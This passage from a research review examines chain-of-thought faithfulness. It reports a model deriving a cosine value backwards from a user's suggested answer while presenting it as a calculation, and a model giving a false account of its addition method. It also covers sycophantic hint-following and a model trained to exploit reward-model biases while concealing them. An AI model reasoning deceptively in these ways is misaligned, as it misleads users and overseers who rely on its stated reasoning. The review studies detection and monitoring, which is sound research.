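In the last case the user says they worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku again needs cos(23423), which it will then multiply by 5. A real calculation would start with the cosine and finish with the product. The graph shows the reverse:

5 × cos(23423) = 4, so cos(23423) = 4 / 5 = 0.8

Features for the "4" in the user's message combine with features for "5" and "divide by 5" to activate a feature for "4 / 5 → 0.8", which promotes the digit 8. The "5" comes partly from the question and partly from the words "Multiplying this by 5" in Haiku's own response. Haiku then presents 0.8 as the value of the cosine.

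The cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. (In degrees, it is about 0.92.) A reader who checked the step to one decimal place could therefore accept it and would have no reason to suspect that the figure came from the user.

The written step probably also affects what follows, because 0.8 times 5 is 4. Like the false figure for Jupiter, it could therefore pass a mediation test while misleading the reader.

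### Suppressing the features and changing the hint

Lindsey and colleagues tested the backwards route by suppressing each of its main groups of features. Suppressing any group weakened the features downstream of it. Suppressing "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" made Haiku less likely to begin its number with an 8, and suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved its response away from 0.8.

The changes in the output are more convincing than the effects of one feature on another. The way the researchers intervene forces some of those feature effects to agree with the graph, at least up to the layer where the intervention ends. The output comes from the original model and could disagree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as the most important check.

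They then changed the user's suggested answer. If Haiku was working backwards, a different suggestion should have produced a different cosine. A suggested answer of 3, for example, requires a cosine of 3 / 5 = 0.6. Haiku consistently wrote a chain of thought that ended at the suggested answer. When they did the same with the square root problem, Haiku took the square root of 64 to be 8 every time and reached the correct answer, although it sometimes second-guessed itself.

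This last experiment is a hint test, which anyone could run without seeing inside the model. It is useful here because the graphs predicted its result. The cosine graph had a path from the suggested answer to the intermediate number, while the square root graph did not, and only the cosine problem was sensitive to the suggestion.

Haiku also works backwards when it writes rhyming couplets. If the first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" become active at the line break, before Haiku has written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then influence the words leading up to the rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for a different word at the line break, and Haiku ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found such features in only about half the poems they examined, so either Haiku doesn't always plan or the transcoder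 misses some of its plans.

Choosing the rhyme first is a sensible way to write a couplet, and it isn't unfaithful because the couplet doesn't describe how Haiku wrote it. The same ability to work backwards produces an unfaithful chain of thought when the model derives a number from the conclusion but presents it as the result of a calculation.

### The addition that Haiku explained afterwards

The best-known example from this research involves no chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, with an answer in one word, and it replied 95. The graph shows two paths running side by side:

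- **Rough size.** A feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This activates a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** A feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Lindsey and colleagues describe the last-digit step as a lookup table because the model seems to have memorised the sums of single digits, as many people do. The same feature is active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In one table of astronomical observations, it helps the model predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes ended at minute 45.

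When asked how it had got 95, Haiku described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The graph for the answer contained the same two parallel paths as before and no carrying.

The model's explanation is false, but it came after the answer, so it couldn't have helped to produce that answer. Neither a hint nor a desired conclusion shaped the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to separate learning processes. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add by having its weights adjusted until the sums came out right, and nothing required the two to agree. This is good evidence that a model can lack access to its own method, which is one reason a chain of thought might be wrong without being motivated. It doesn't show how often that happens while a model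 is still working towards its answer.

### Why did the model use the hint at all?

The cosine graph shows how a 4 in the user's message became a 0.8 in the response, but not why Haiku used the 4. Lindsey and colleagues call this a notable missing piece. They suggest that features related to sycophancy, or to using hints, might be involved, but their graphs can't show this.

The gap exists because attribution graphs hold attention fixed. An attention head compares a *query*, computed at the position where the model is writing, with a *key* at each earlier position, and draws most heavily on the positions that match best. The graph shows what information the heads carried from the hint, but not why they attended to it.

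Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this makes the graph essentially useless. One is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. Haiku answers B, and the graph attributes this to a feature that is active on text following "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. This is a problem for faithfulness research because most hint tests use multiple-choice questions.

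Anthropic's researchers addressed the general problem four months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that a head's score for a pair of positions is a product of the two residual streams, with a weight matrix between them. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_i · W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors

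The activations a_i and directions u_i belong to features at the position where the model is writing, b_j and v_j belong to features at the earlier position, and W_QK is the head's weight matrix. Researchers can sort the terms by size to see which pairs of features drew the head's attention. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each link in the graph to find which heads are worth examining.

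Kamath and colleagues used this method to re-examine the question about the war. The heads that carried the "B" responded to "correct answer" features on the 1945 option, and responded more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Adding those features to a wrong option and reducing them on the right one changed the model's answer. They couldn't fully trace how the "correct answer" features arose, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

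Another of their cases is closer to a user suggesting an answer. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attended to "banana" if the stated colour matched and others if it didn't, and the answer depended on which set was active. Haiku didn't seem to recall the colour first and then compare it. The same heads helped to check "18+5=23", again with no clear sign that the model had computed the sum. A model may therefore be able to judge a suggested answer without working out its own. If so, it could accept or reject a hint before doing any of the reasoning it then writes, though Kamath and colleagues did not test this.

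None of their examples contains a hint or an unfaithful chain of thought, and no published follow-up seems to have applied the method to the cosine prompt. The method also explains only the score that an attention head gives to one position. Positions compete for attention, so researchers still have to look by hand for whatever lowered the scores elsewhere. This matters for hints because Haiku's reliance on the user's 4 may depend as much on how it represented "cos(23423)" as on anything in the hint.

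Tools for tracing attention have since spread beyond Anthropic. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses extra training to make attention sparse, so that a few features account for each connection between positions. Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring the features of open models, announced circuit tracing with attention in April 2026. Other new tools still leave attention out. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents software that trained a cross-layer transcoder on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight processors, but the graphs the software produces hold attention fixed. The abstract of *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 ICML paper, states that "we lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token".

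The closest evidence on hints comes from studies of sycophancy that don't use attribution graphs. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares a plain run of a model with one in which a suggested wrong answer misleads it. Activations are copied from the plain run into the misled one, one layer at a time, to find where the suggestion takes effect. The suggestion already influences activations at the last token around layer 12, whereas the model retrieves an answer from layer 17 onwards. The paper attributes this early influence to a group of "opinion heads". This suggests that the user's answer can influence the model before it retrieves its own.

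*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) examines conversations in which a user disputes the model's first answer. In Gemma-3, the heads most closely linked to sycophancy attended mainly to the later part of the conversation, including the user's objection, and steering them made the model give in less often. Both studies locate the parts of the model that carry a user's opinion, but neither explains why those parts determine the model's answer on some questions and not others.

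Attention to a hint may not be what causes a model to work backwards from it. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of several kinds of sycophancy, found that removing the head whose attention shifted most had almost no effect on the output. That head's attention shifted because of information already in the residual stream. If a future graph showed which features drew Haiku's attention to the 4, someone would still have to intervene on those features to establish that they mattered.

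### How far the cosine case reaches

The cosine case does well by the earlier standards for a causal claim about how the model computed its answer. The graph predicted which features mattered, suppressing them changed the output, and the prediction held for other suggested answers. There is no result on why the model ran that computation. The case also covers only one problem, one model and one kind of hint.

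Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, which they describe as existence proofs and a biased sample, and they call the cosine example somewhat artificial. They also had a clear guess about what they would find, because the prompt combined a suggested answer with a calculation the model couldn't do. An auditor with an ordinary trace wouldn't know which of its thousands of tokens to examine, and each graph explains only one token.

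The researchers exposed a concealed influence in one other case, and there too they knew beforehand what to look for. They studied a model that Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of *reward models*, which score responses during training. The model had also been penalised for mentioning those biases. A feature for the biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only 1 of 100 when the same text lacked the conversational format. One of the biases was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability that the model would start such a verse from about 48% to about 12%. This result is stronger than the cosine example in one respect, because the influence appeared across many conversations.

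A graph is also better at showing that a route exists than that it doesn't. The backwards path from 4 to 0.8 was visible, and the suppression experiments confirmed it. When Haiku claimed to use a calculator, the evidence against the claim was that the graph showed no calculation, but one could have been in the error terms. On one garbled request to write malware, almost all the activity on the garbled words was in the error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused. Graphs also omit features that are inactive because others suppress them, so a graph of what the model wrote may give little help in explaining why it didn't write "you told me the answer was 4".

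Even a clear path in the graph can be misleading, because it describes the replacement model rather than the original. In general tests of the method, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the results were similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew with each further layer. The match is close enough to make a graph worth testing, but the tests are still needed.

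Claude 3.5 Haiku is also not a reasoning model, and its chain of thought on the cosine problem was only a few lines long. Reasoning models check their work, abandon approaches and return to earlier steps, any of which might expose an invented cosine value or build further on it. Researchers have begun to graph what reasoning training changes in a model, as in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), and Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs in its pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, but neither provides a case comparable to the cosine problem in a long chain of thought.

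### A detector built from graphs

Lindsey and colleagues wondered whether unfaithful reasoning leaves a signature that recurs across prompts and that a classifier could learn to recognise. The closest attempt so far to find one is CIE-Scorer, the detector in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. It maps a model's computation with attribution graphs and builds on CRV, a method introduced in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025). CRV draws a graph for each step of a chain of thought and feeds summary statistics, such as the number of active features and the density of their connections, to a classifier meant to detect faulty reasoning.

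CIE-Scorer works sentence by sentence. It finds tokens the model was uncertain about, replaces each with an alternative, and has the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. A token counts as important if the replacement changes the sentence's meaning or the model's predictions about what comes next. The detector then traces a small graph through only the important tokens, and a neural network condenses the graph into a vector.

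This gives one vector per sentence for the "internal" reasoning. For the "external" reasoning, the detector averages the model's activations over the words of each sentence at the fifteenth layer. It links the sentences in each set according to their order and similarity, and then finds the matching between the two sets that costs least. A matching costs more when the paired sentences differ in content or when their connections to other sentences differ. The total cost is the unfaithfulness score *s*. During training, each trace adds to the loss as follows:

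faithful trace: *s*

unfaithful trace: max(0, *m* − *s*)

Training pushes the scores of faithful traces towards zero and the scores of unfaithful traces above a margin *m*. After training, the detector flags any trace whose score exceeds a threshold.

The data are chains of thought by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from FaithCoT-Bench, which Shen and colleagues' experts labelled by reading the text. The table gives accuracy and then F1, which rises when a detector catches more unfaithful traces and falls when it raises more false alarms. The last column shows the results for a language model that judged the text against a list of criteria.

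| Questions | CIE-Scorer | CRV | Judge reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logical deduction) | 69.0 / 60.8 | Ran out of memory | 52.9 / 59.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 78.0 / 71.5 | 68.0 / 66.7 | 61.1 / 67.3 |
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 77.0 / 72.8 | 63.0 / 62.8 | 73.7 / 70.3 |
| HLE-Bio (specialist biomedicine) | 78.0 / 79.7 | Ran out of memory | 70.2 / 69.2 |

CIE-Scorer has the best result in every row and also beat nine other methods. On three of the four datasets, however, its F1 is only 1.4 to 4.2 points higher than the judge's. Its lead over the judge is largest on HLE-Bio, where a simpler method that tracks the probability of the final answer as the trace unfolds reached an F1 of 76.2.

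It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from the graphs. The researchers ran ablations that simplified the choice of tokens, removed links between sentences and took out the network that condenses each graph, and the results generally got worse. None of these ablations replaced the graphs with the model's ordinary activations, which would be the natural comparison.

The labels are a deeper problem, because they teach the detector to predict what careful readers would call unfaithful. In the cosine case, a reader couldn't tell from "0.8" alone that it came from the user's 4, and might well have labelled the step faithful. A detector that correctly flagged the step would then have been scored as wrong. Training on such labels could even teach a detector to ignore these cases.

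The detector's signal also doesn't carry over reliably from one subject to another. When trained on HLE-Bio, the detector had an F1 on LogicQA 1.036 times as high as a version trained on LogicQA itself. But transfers to or from AQuA, the mathematical dataset, mostly gave less than half the usual F1. The researchers take this to mean that mathematical traces differ from the rest. The tests used ordinary questions without a planted hint, so they don't show whether the detector would detect a model working backwards from one.

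## Is the answer settled before the reasoning is written?

In the cosine case, Haiku derived 0.8 from the 4 that the user had suggested, so the conclusion came before the step that was meant to support it. An attribution graph can establish this for one token of one response. To learn how often models start from an answer, researchers have used methods that take less work per response and applied them to thousands of responses. Some researchers alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Others train probes to predict the answer from activations before the reasoning is finished, or before it has begun.

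These methods can show that a model could already give its answer, or that its activations already predict it. The answer is settled only if nothing the model goes on to write will change it, and neither finding shows that.

### Cutting the reasoning short

The early tests needed no access to activations. For *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They cut each chain after every sentence, asked the model for an answer, and compared it with the answer it gave after the full chain. If the answers matched from the beginning, the later sentences had made no difference to the answer.

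The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA's algebra problems.

In another test, researchers inserted a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. One problem states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it got 6% instead. It then chose 4.67% because 6% was not among the options. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as in the first test.

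How much a chain of thought improved accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model used it. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet cutting it short changed the answer more often than on any other task except AQuA.

Lanham and colleagues forced models to answer early and took an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model that can guess correctly when forced to answer early may still work the problem out when it has room to write.

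### Reading the answer before the first word

Cox and colleagues looked for the answer inside five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model. The models answered four sets of yes-or-no questions, judging whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the residual stream at that colon, before the model had written anything.

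They used 500 questions to compute a direction **w** at each layer and scored 500 new questions against it:

**w** = (mean of **x** before "yes" answers) − (mean of **x** before "no" answers)

score = cos(**x**, **w**)

Here **x** is the residual stream at the colon, and a high score predicts "yes". The researchers shuffled which option was (A) and which was (B), so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

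| Questions | Gemma 2 9B accuracy, no CoT | Gemma 2 9B accuracy, with CoT | Gemma 2 9B probe AUC | Probe AUC across five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 0.988–1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0.993–0.998 |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 0.688–0.878 |

The AUC exceeded 0.9 for most combinations of model and task. It was lowest on logical deduction, where Gemma 2 9B gained most from a chain of thought. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out their answers to logical deduction questions while writing.

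Gemma 2 2B got only 77% of the anachronism questions right, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.997. A probe that detected only the correct answer could not score that high, so this one must have picked up the model's mistakes as well.

These answers could still change, even though they were predictable. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, models kept their answers at least 80% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers substituted a chain of thought that pointed to the wrong answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions, the task on which the probes were nearly perfect.

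The mismatch is different on logical deduction. The two smaller Qwen models never changed their answers when an ellipsis replaced the reasoning, although probes at the colon predicted those answers poorly, with AUCs of about 0.7. The models could evidently answer without the written reasoning, and they may have computed the answer only when they had to choose.

### Pushing the model towards the wrong answer

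To test whether **w** helps cause the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the models by adding α**w** to the residual stream. A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They started with questions the model had answered correctly, so a successful push produced an error. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to **w**.

For every model and task, steering along **w** changed more answers than steering along random vectors. The random vectors also changed many answers, levelling off at around 50%, the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random vectors affected them less.

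After a successful push, the model sometimes invented a premise to support its answer, which Cox and colleagues call *confabulation*. In one question about the footballer Lionel Messi, the unsteered model stated a true premise and correctly judged the sentence implausible. When the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and judged the sentence plausible. In other cases the premises stayed true, but the conclusion did not follow from them. One model stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

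They argue that confabulation shows intact reasoning, because a model has to select false premises from which the conclusion follows. But in a random sample of 200 changed answers, an automated judge found only 47 with invented premises that supported the conclusion. Another 40 had true premises that didn't support it. The largest group, 108 answers, had false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which is what general disruption would produce. The cases with true premises are also ambiguous, because the steering may have acted directly on the answer word.

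The experiment still shows that pushing the model towards an answer can change the facts it states as well as its conclusion. It is less clear what the direction represents. When the researchers translated **w** into the words it most promotes, they usually found general terms such as "impossible". They suggest that the probe detects a judgement like "this is anachronistic", which in context is enough to determine the answer.

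The effect mostly disappeared in the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The probes were considerably less accurate on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. Steering changed hardly more answers than the random baseline did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning makes a model's answer depend more on the text of its trace and less on what it represented beforehand. Their steering method may also not suit reasoning models. For this model, they have shown that activations before the trace can predict some answers, but not that those activations cause the answers.

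### Following the answer through a long trace

Boppana and colleagues studied two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in each trace, they used three methods to predict which of four options the model would finally choose.

The first was an attention probe, which takes the activations at every token so far, learns how much weight to give each token, and classifies the result. They also forced the model to answer immediately, as Lanham and colleagues had done. Finally, they gave the partial trace to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which option the trace was heading towards. This text monitor could reply "N/A" if the trace did not yet favour one.

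Averaged over positions in R1's MMLU traces, the attention probe, which combines activations across tokens, predicted the final answer 88% of the time. A linear probe, which uses one token's activations at a time, was right 32% of the time, close to the 28% for an attention probe trained on random labels. So R1 does not seem to keep its current answer in a readable form at every token, and testing only the linear probe could have suggested that the answer wasn't there at all.

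On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the attention probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science questions, all three began much lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise the difference by comparing how fast the accuracy curves rise:

performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

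A score near zero means that each stretch of text helps the probe and the monitor about equally. R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The probe is weaker on GPQA-Diamond, which alone could have produced a low score, but forced answers gave almost the same contrast, with 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The difference was smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

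The score compares slopes, so a probe that stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant margin would score zero. The score also depends on how readily the monitor gives an answer, and the researchers had told the monitor to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early. Still, on easy questions, R1's activations predict its answer well before its text indicates one, and this basic result doesn't depend on the score's exact values.

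On an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in option B was above 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the probe first predicted an answer based on the older Python 2 syntax, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. But at the 38th step, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

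The Python case shows that a probe can predict an answer confidently before the answer is settled. The probes for R1 were well calibrated, so about one in ten predictions made with 90% confidence should be wrong. In some of those cases, the rest of the trace changes the outcome.

Backtracking and sudden realisations offer a further check, because they would serve no purpose if the model had already settled its answer. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below it. These traces contained 0.020 such changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern, with 0.053 against 0.096. Boppana and colleagues conclude that backtracking reflects real uncertainty, and say it occurs "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe's prediction shifts substantially. The rates support the weaker claim that changes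 of course are less common in confident traces, where they still occur about half as often as in the others.

On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider after a shift in the probe's prediction as in other stretches of text, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. The results also changed with the window size. Backtracking is therefore some evidence that a trace as a whole involves uncertainty, but an individual "wait" does not reliably mark the moment the answer changed.

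The answers of smaller models trained on R1's outputs were also harder to predict at the start of their MMLU traces. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, predictions at that point were near chance. The smaller models had presumably learned fewer of the answers and had to work out more of them.

The researchers stopped R1 once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer. This saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy, so most of the text after that point had done little for accuracy. For the same reason, some training methods remove text written after a model has committed to an answer.

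### Working the answer out on the page

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for arithmetic, using short problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After seeing three worked examples, the model writes out the equations, finds B = 5 and then gives A = 6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each combination of position, layer and variable to predict the variable's value.

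Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing its solution to problems of this form, the best probe for B was right about half the time and the best probe for A 18% of the time. Accuracy for both rose to nearly 100% during the chain of thought, typically a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. All nine models tested, from 3 to 34 billion parameters, followed this pattern.

Weak probes may explain the early failures, since linear probes did badly on R1. But this is less of a concern here because Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each position in problems with a fixed layout, whereas the linear probe for R1 had to work anywhere in a long trace.

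They also used *activation patching*, which replaces some of a model's activations on one problem with its activations on another. Replacing activations within the chain of thought could switch the final answer to that of the other problem, while replacing them at the question had little effect. The written steps stayed fixed during this test, so changes at the question could not alter them. The result shows that the final answer draws on the chain of thought rather than on a result stored at the question, but it does not show what shaped the chain of thought.

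Kudo and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and that of Cox and colleagues to the tasks. A model can judge a statement about sport from memory, but it needs intermediate results to work out a sum with several steps. It also needs them for logical deduction, where Cox and colleagues' probes performed poorly too.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the role of difficulty more directly. They took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy in brackets. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

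| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on tasks that were harder for them. The type of corruption explains little of this difference. When the researchers altered numbers in both GSM8K and a harder set of arithmetic problems, Gemma followed the error 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on the harder set. Within MMLU, where every question has the same format, Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on "global facts".

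Human checks reduced the contrast but did not remove it. On a random sample, annotators found a rate of 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K.

The low rate on GSM8K does not necessarily contradict Kudo and colleagues, who also used arithmetic. A model that recovers from a corrupted step need not have computed the answer in advance. It still has the question in its context and room to write, so it may redo the sum. Jia and Mu measure whether the text constrains the answer, and they note that a model can ignore a corrupted step even if its original reasoning matched its internal computation.

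The third row is weaker evidence about reasoning models than it appears. The researchers corrupted steps that DeepSeek-R1-Distill wrote after its thinking section had ended. The model still had access to the full trace, so it could recover the answer from there. They attribute the low error rates to reinforcement learning, but this small model was trained to imitate R1's outputs, with no reinforcement learning of its own.

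Two other studies show how much this dependence varies between models. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted a reasoning step and measured how much the model's margin for the correct answer over the closest alternative changed. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B's margin fell by 84%. Gemma-2-9B solved 99% of the puzzles, yet its margin grew by about half when a step was corrupted. Across models and tasks, the steps in roughly the last 15 to 30% of the chain added little.

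Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced activations at chain-of-thought tokens with activations from a run without a chain of thought. On a set of commonsense questions, this had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B beyond the effect of replacing activations at other tokens. They caution that such a result doesn't prove the model ignored its reasoning, because attention may have carried the relevant information to other positions in earlier layers.

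### Is the probe detecting the next word?

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, raise a more basic objection to answer probes. Suppose a model working on the planet question considers Mars before choosing Jupiter. Just before it writes "Mars", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that word, and the same is true of "Jupiter" a few lines later. A probe that detects "Jupiter" just before the model writes it may be detecting the next word rather than a decision.

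To separate the two, they built puzzles with several candidate answers and found the places where Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. At the token just before the name, they trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another of the same design to predict the final answer. The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 23.4%, while the second was right only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6%. The baselines differ because the next candidate is always wrong, which leaves one fewer option to guess from.

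They define the *emission gap* as the difference between the two probes' gains over their baselines:

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 0.58. Both models were writing ordinary requested explanations, with no separate thinking mode.

The probe's accuracy on the final answer followed the same pattern. It was at chance sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote the answer in its conclusion, rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. Viewed alone, the peak could easily be mistaken for the moment the model decided on its answer.

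The probe might have missed a final answer that was already present. To test this, Han and colleagues added the answer's vector to the activations at reduced strength. At a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 32%, so it could detect a fairly weak signal of that form. It might still miss an answer that the model represents in another way.

They also found a clear counterexample in a reasoning model. They ran Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled on MMLU and, like Boppana and colleagues, used an attention probe over the whole trace so far. They looked at positions where the next option to appear differed from the final answer. At one of the two layers they tested, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its own baseline by 23.

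Later checks make it unlikely that upcoming words explain the second figure. The probe beat its baseline by 40 points even before the trace had mentioned any option letter. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12%.

Han and colleagues cannot say what reversed the result, because the model, task, positions and type of probe all changed at once. They tried to vary the model and the task separately, but their probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on the puzzles. They rightly treat this as a failed experiment rather than evidence that the information was absent.

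The objection does not overturn the main measurements of Boppana and colleagues. The Qwen3-8B result, obtained with a similar probe, supports the claim that MMLU answers can be predicted early, and forced answers don't rely on a probe. The "New World Order" trace is also difficult to explain as detection of the next word. R1 named every option three times, so a probe that followed the next option should have moved among them, but the probe stayed on B. The objection does mean that a high score alone can't show when the model decided, especially near a point where the model names a candidate.

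This objection is weaker against the probes of Cox and colleagues, because they use the colon before any reasoning, where no answer is about to appear. It remains unclear whether a judgement such as "implausible" amounts to a commitment. A misleading chain of thought easily overturned the answers, which suggests that it often doesn't.

In a final, exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues took the activations from just before one candidate's name and inserted them just before another's. The model then named the inserted candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. Changing the candidate a model is about to mention therefore need not change its final answer, although the researchers had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

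### An early answer can have true reasons

Even conclusive evidence that the answer came first would not show that the stated reasons are false. Lanham and colleagues noted in 2023 that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc. In the planet example without a hint, the model settled on Jupiter before writing its reasoning, but the rotation periods it then cited may still have been its real reasons.

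A probe can't settle this because it predicts which answer the model will give, not why. In the "New World Order" case, it showed that option B was the likely answer before the trace began, but not whether R1 favoured B because of the facts it went on to discuss or because of some unrelated association. R1's statement that it still needed to recall the term looks misleading, but it concerns R1's progress rather than its reason for choosing B.

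Cox and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning can be efficient. A model that is already confident and usually right gains little by deriving the answer again, and may do better to keep it than to follow a mistake in its own text. Post-hoc reasoning is dangerous when the early answer is wrong, as in the Messi example, where the model made up a fact to support it. In that example, the researchers had pushed the model towards "yes" themselves, so they knew what caused the answer. On an ordinary question, someone would have to find the cause, which probes trained on answers changed by a hint are meant to do.

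## How does a hint act on a long trace that never mentions it?

Suppose a prompt says that an expert recommends Neptune, and a reasoning model writes forty sentences about rotation periods, never mentions the expert and answers Neptune. One possible explanation is *early commitment*, in which the model settles on Neptune when it reads the hint and spends the forty sentences justifying that choice. Another is *nudging*, in which the model starts without a settled answer, but the hint slightly biases it toward Neptune each time it chooses which fact to recall, how to phrase it or whether to check it.

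This difference affects how traces can be monitored. If a model commits to an answer early, its activations should contain a signal that a probe could detect before the model writes anything. If hints instead nudge the reasoning, there may be no decisive moment for a probe to detect, and the trace may not contain any single false sentence.

### Can a probe predict that the hint will win?

Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for signs of early commitment in three small models: Qwen-3-8B in thinking mode, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. For the expert and metadata hints, they discarded every response that contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They then trained probes on the residual stream just before the chain of thought began, to predict whether the model would switch to the hinted option.

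The probes could partly predict the outcome before the first word, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82. Cox and colleagues' probes predicted yes-or-no answers much better, mostly with AUCs above 0.9.

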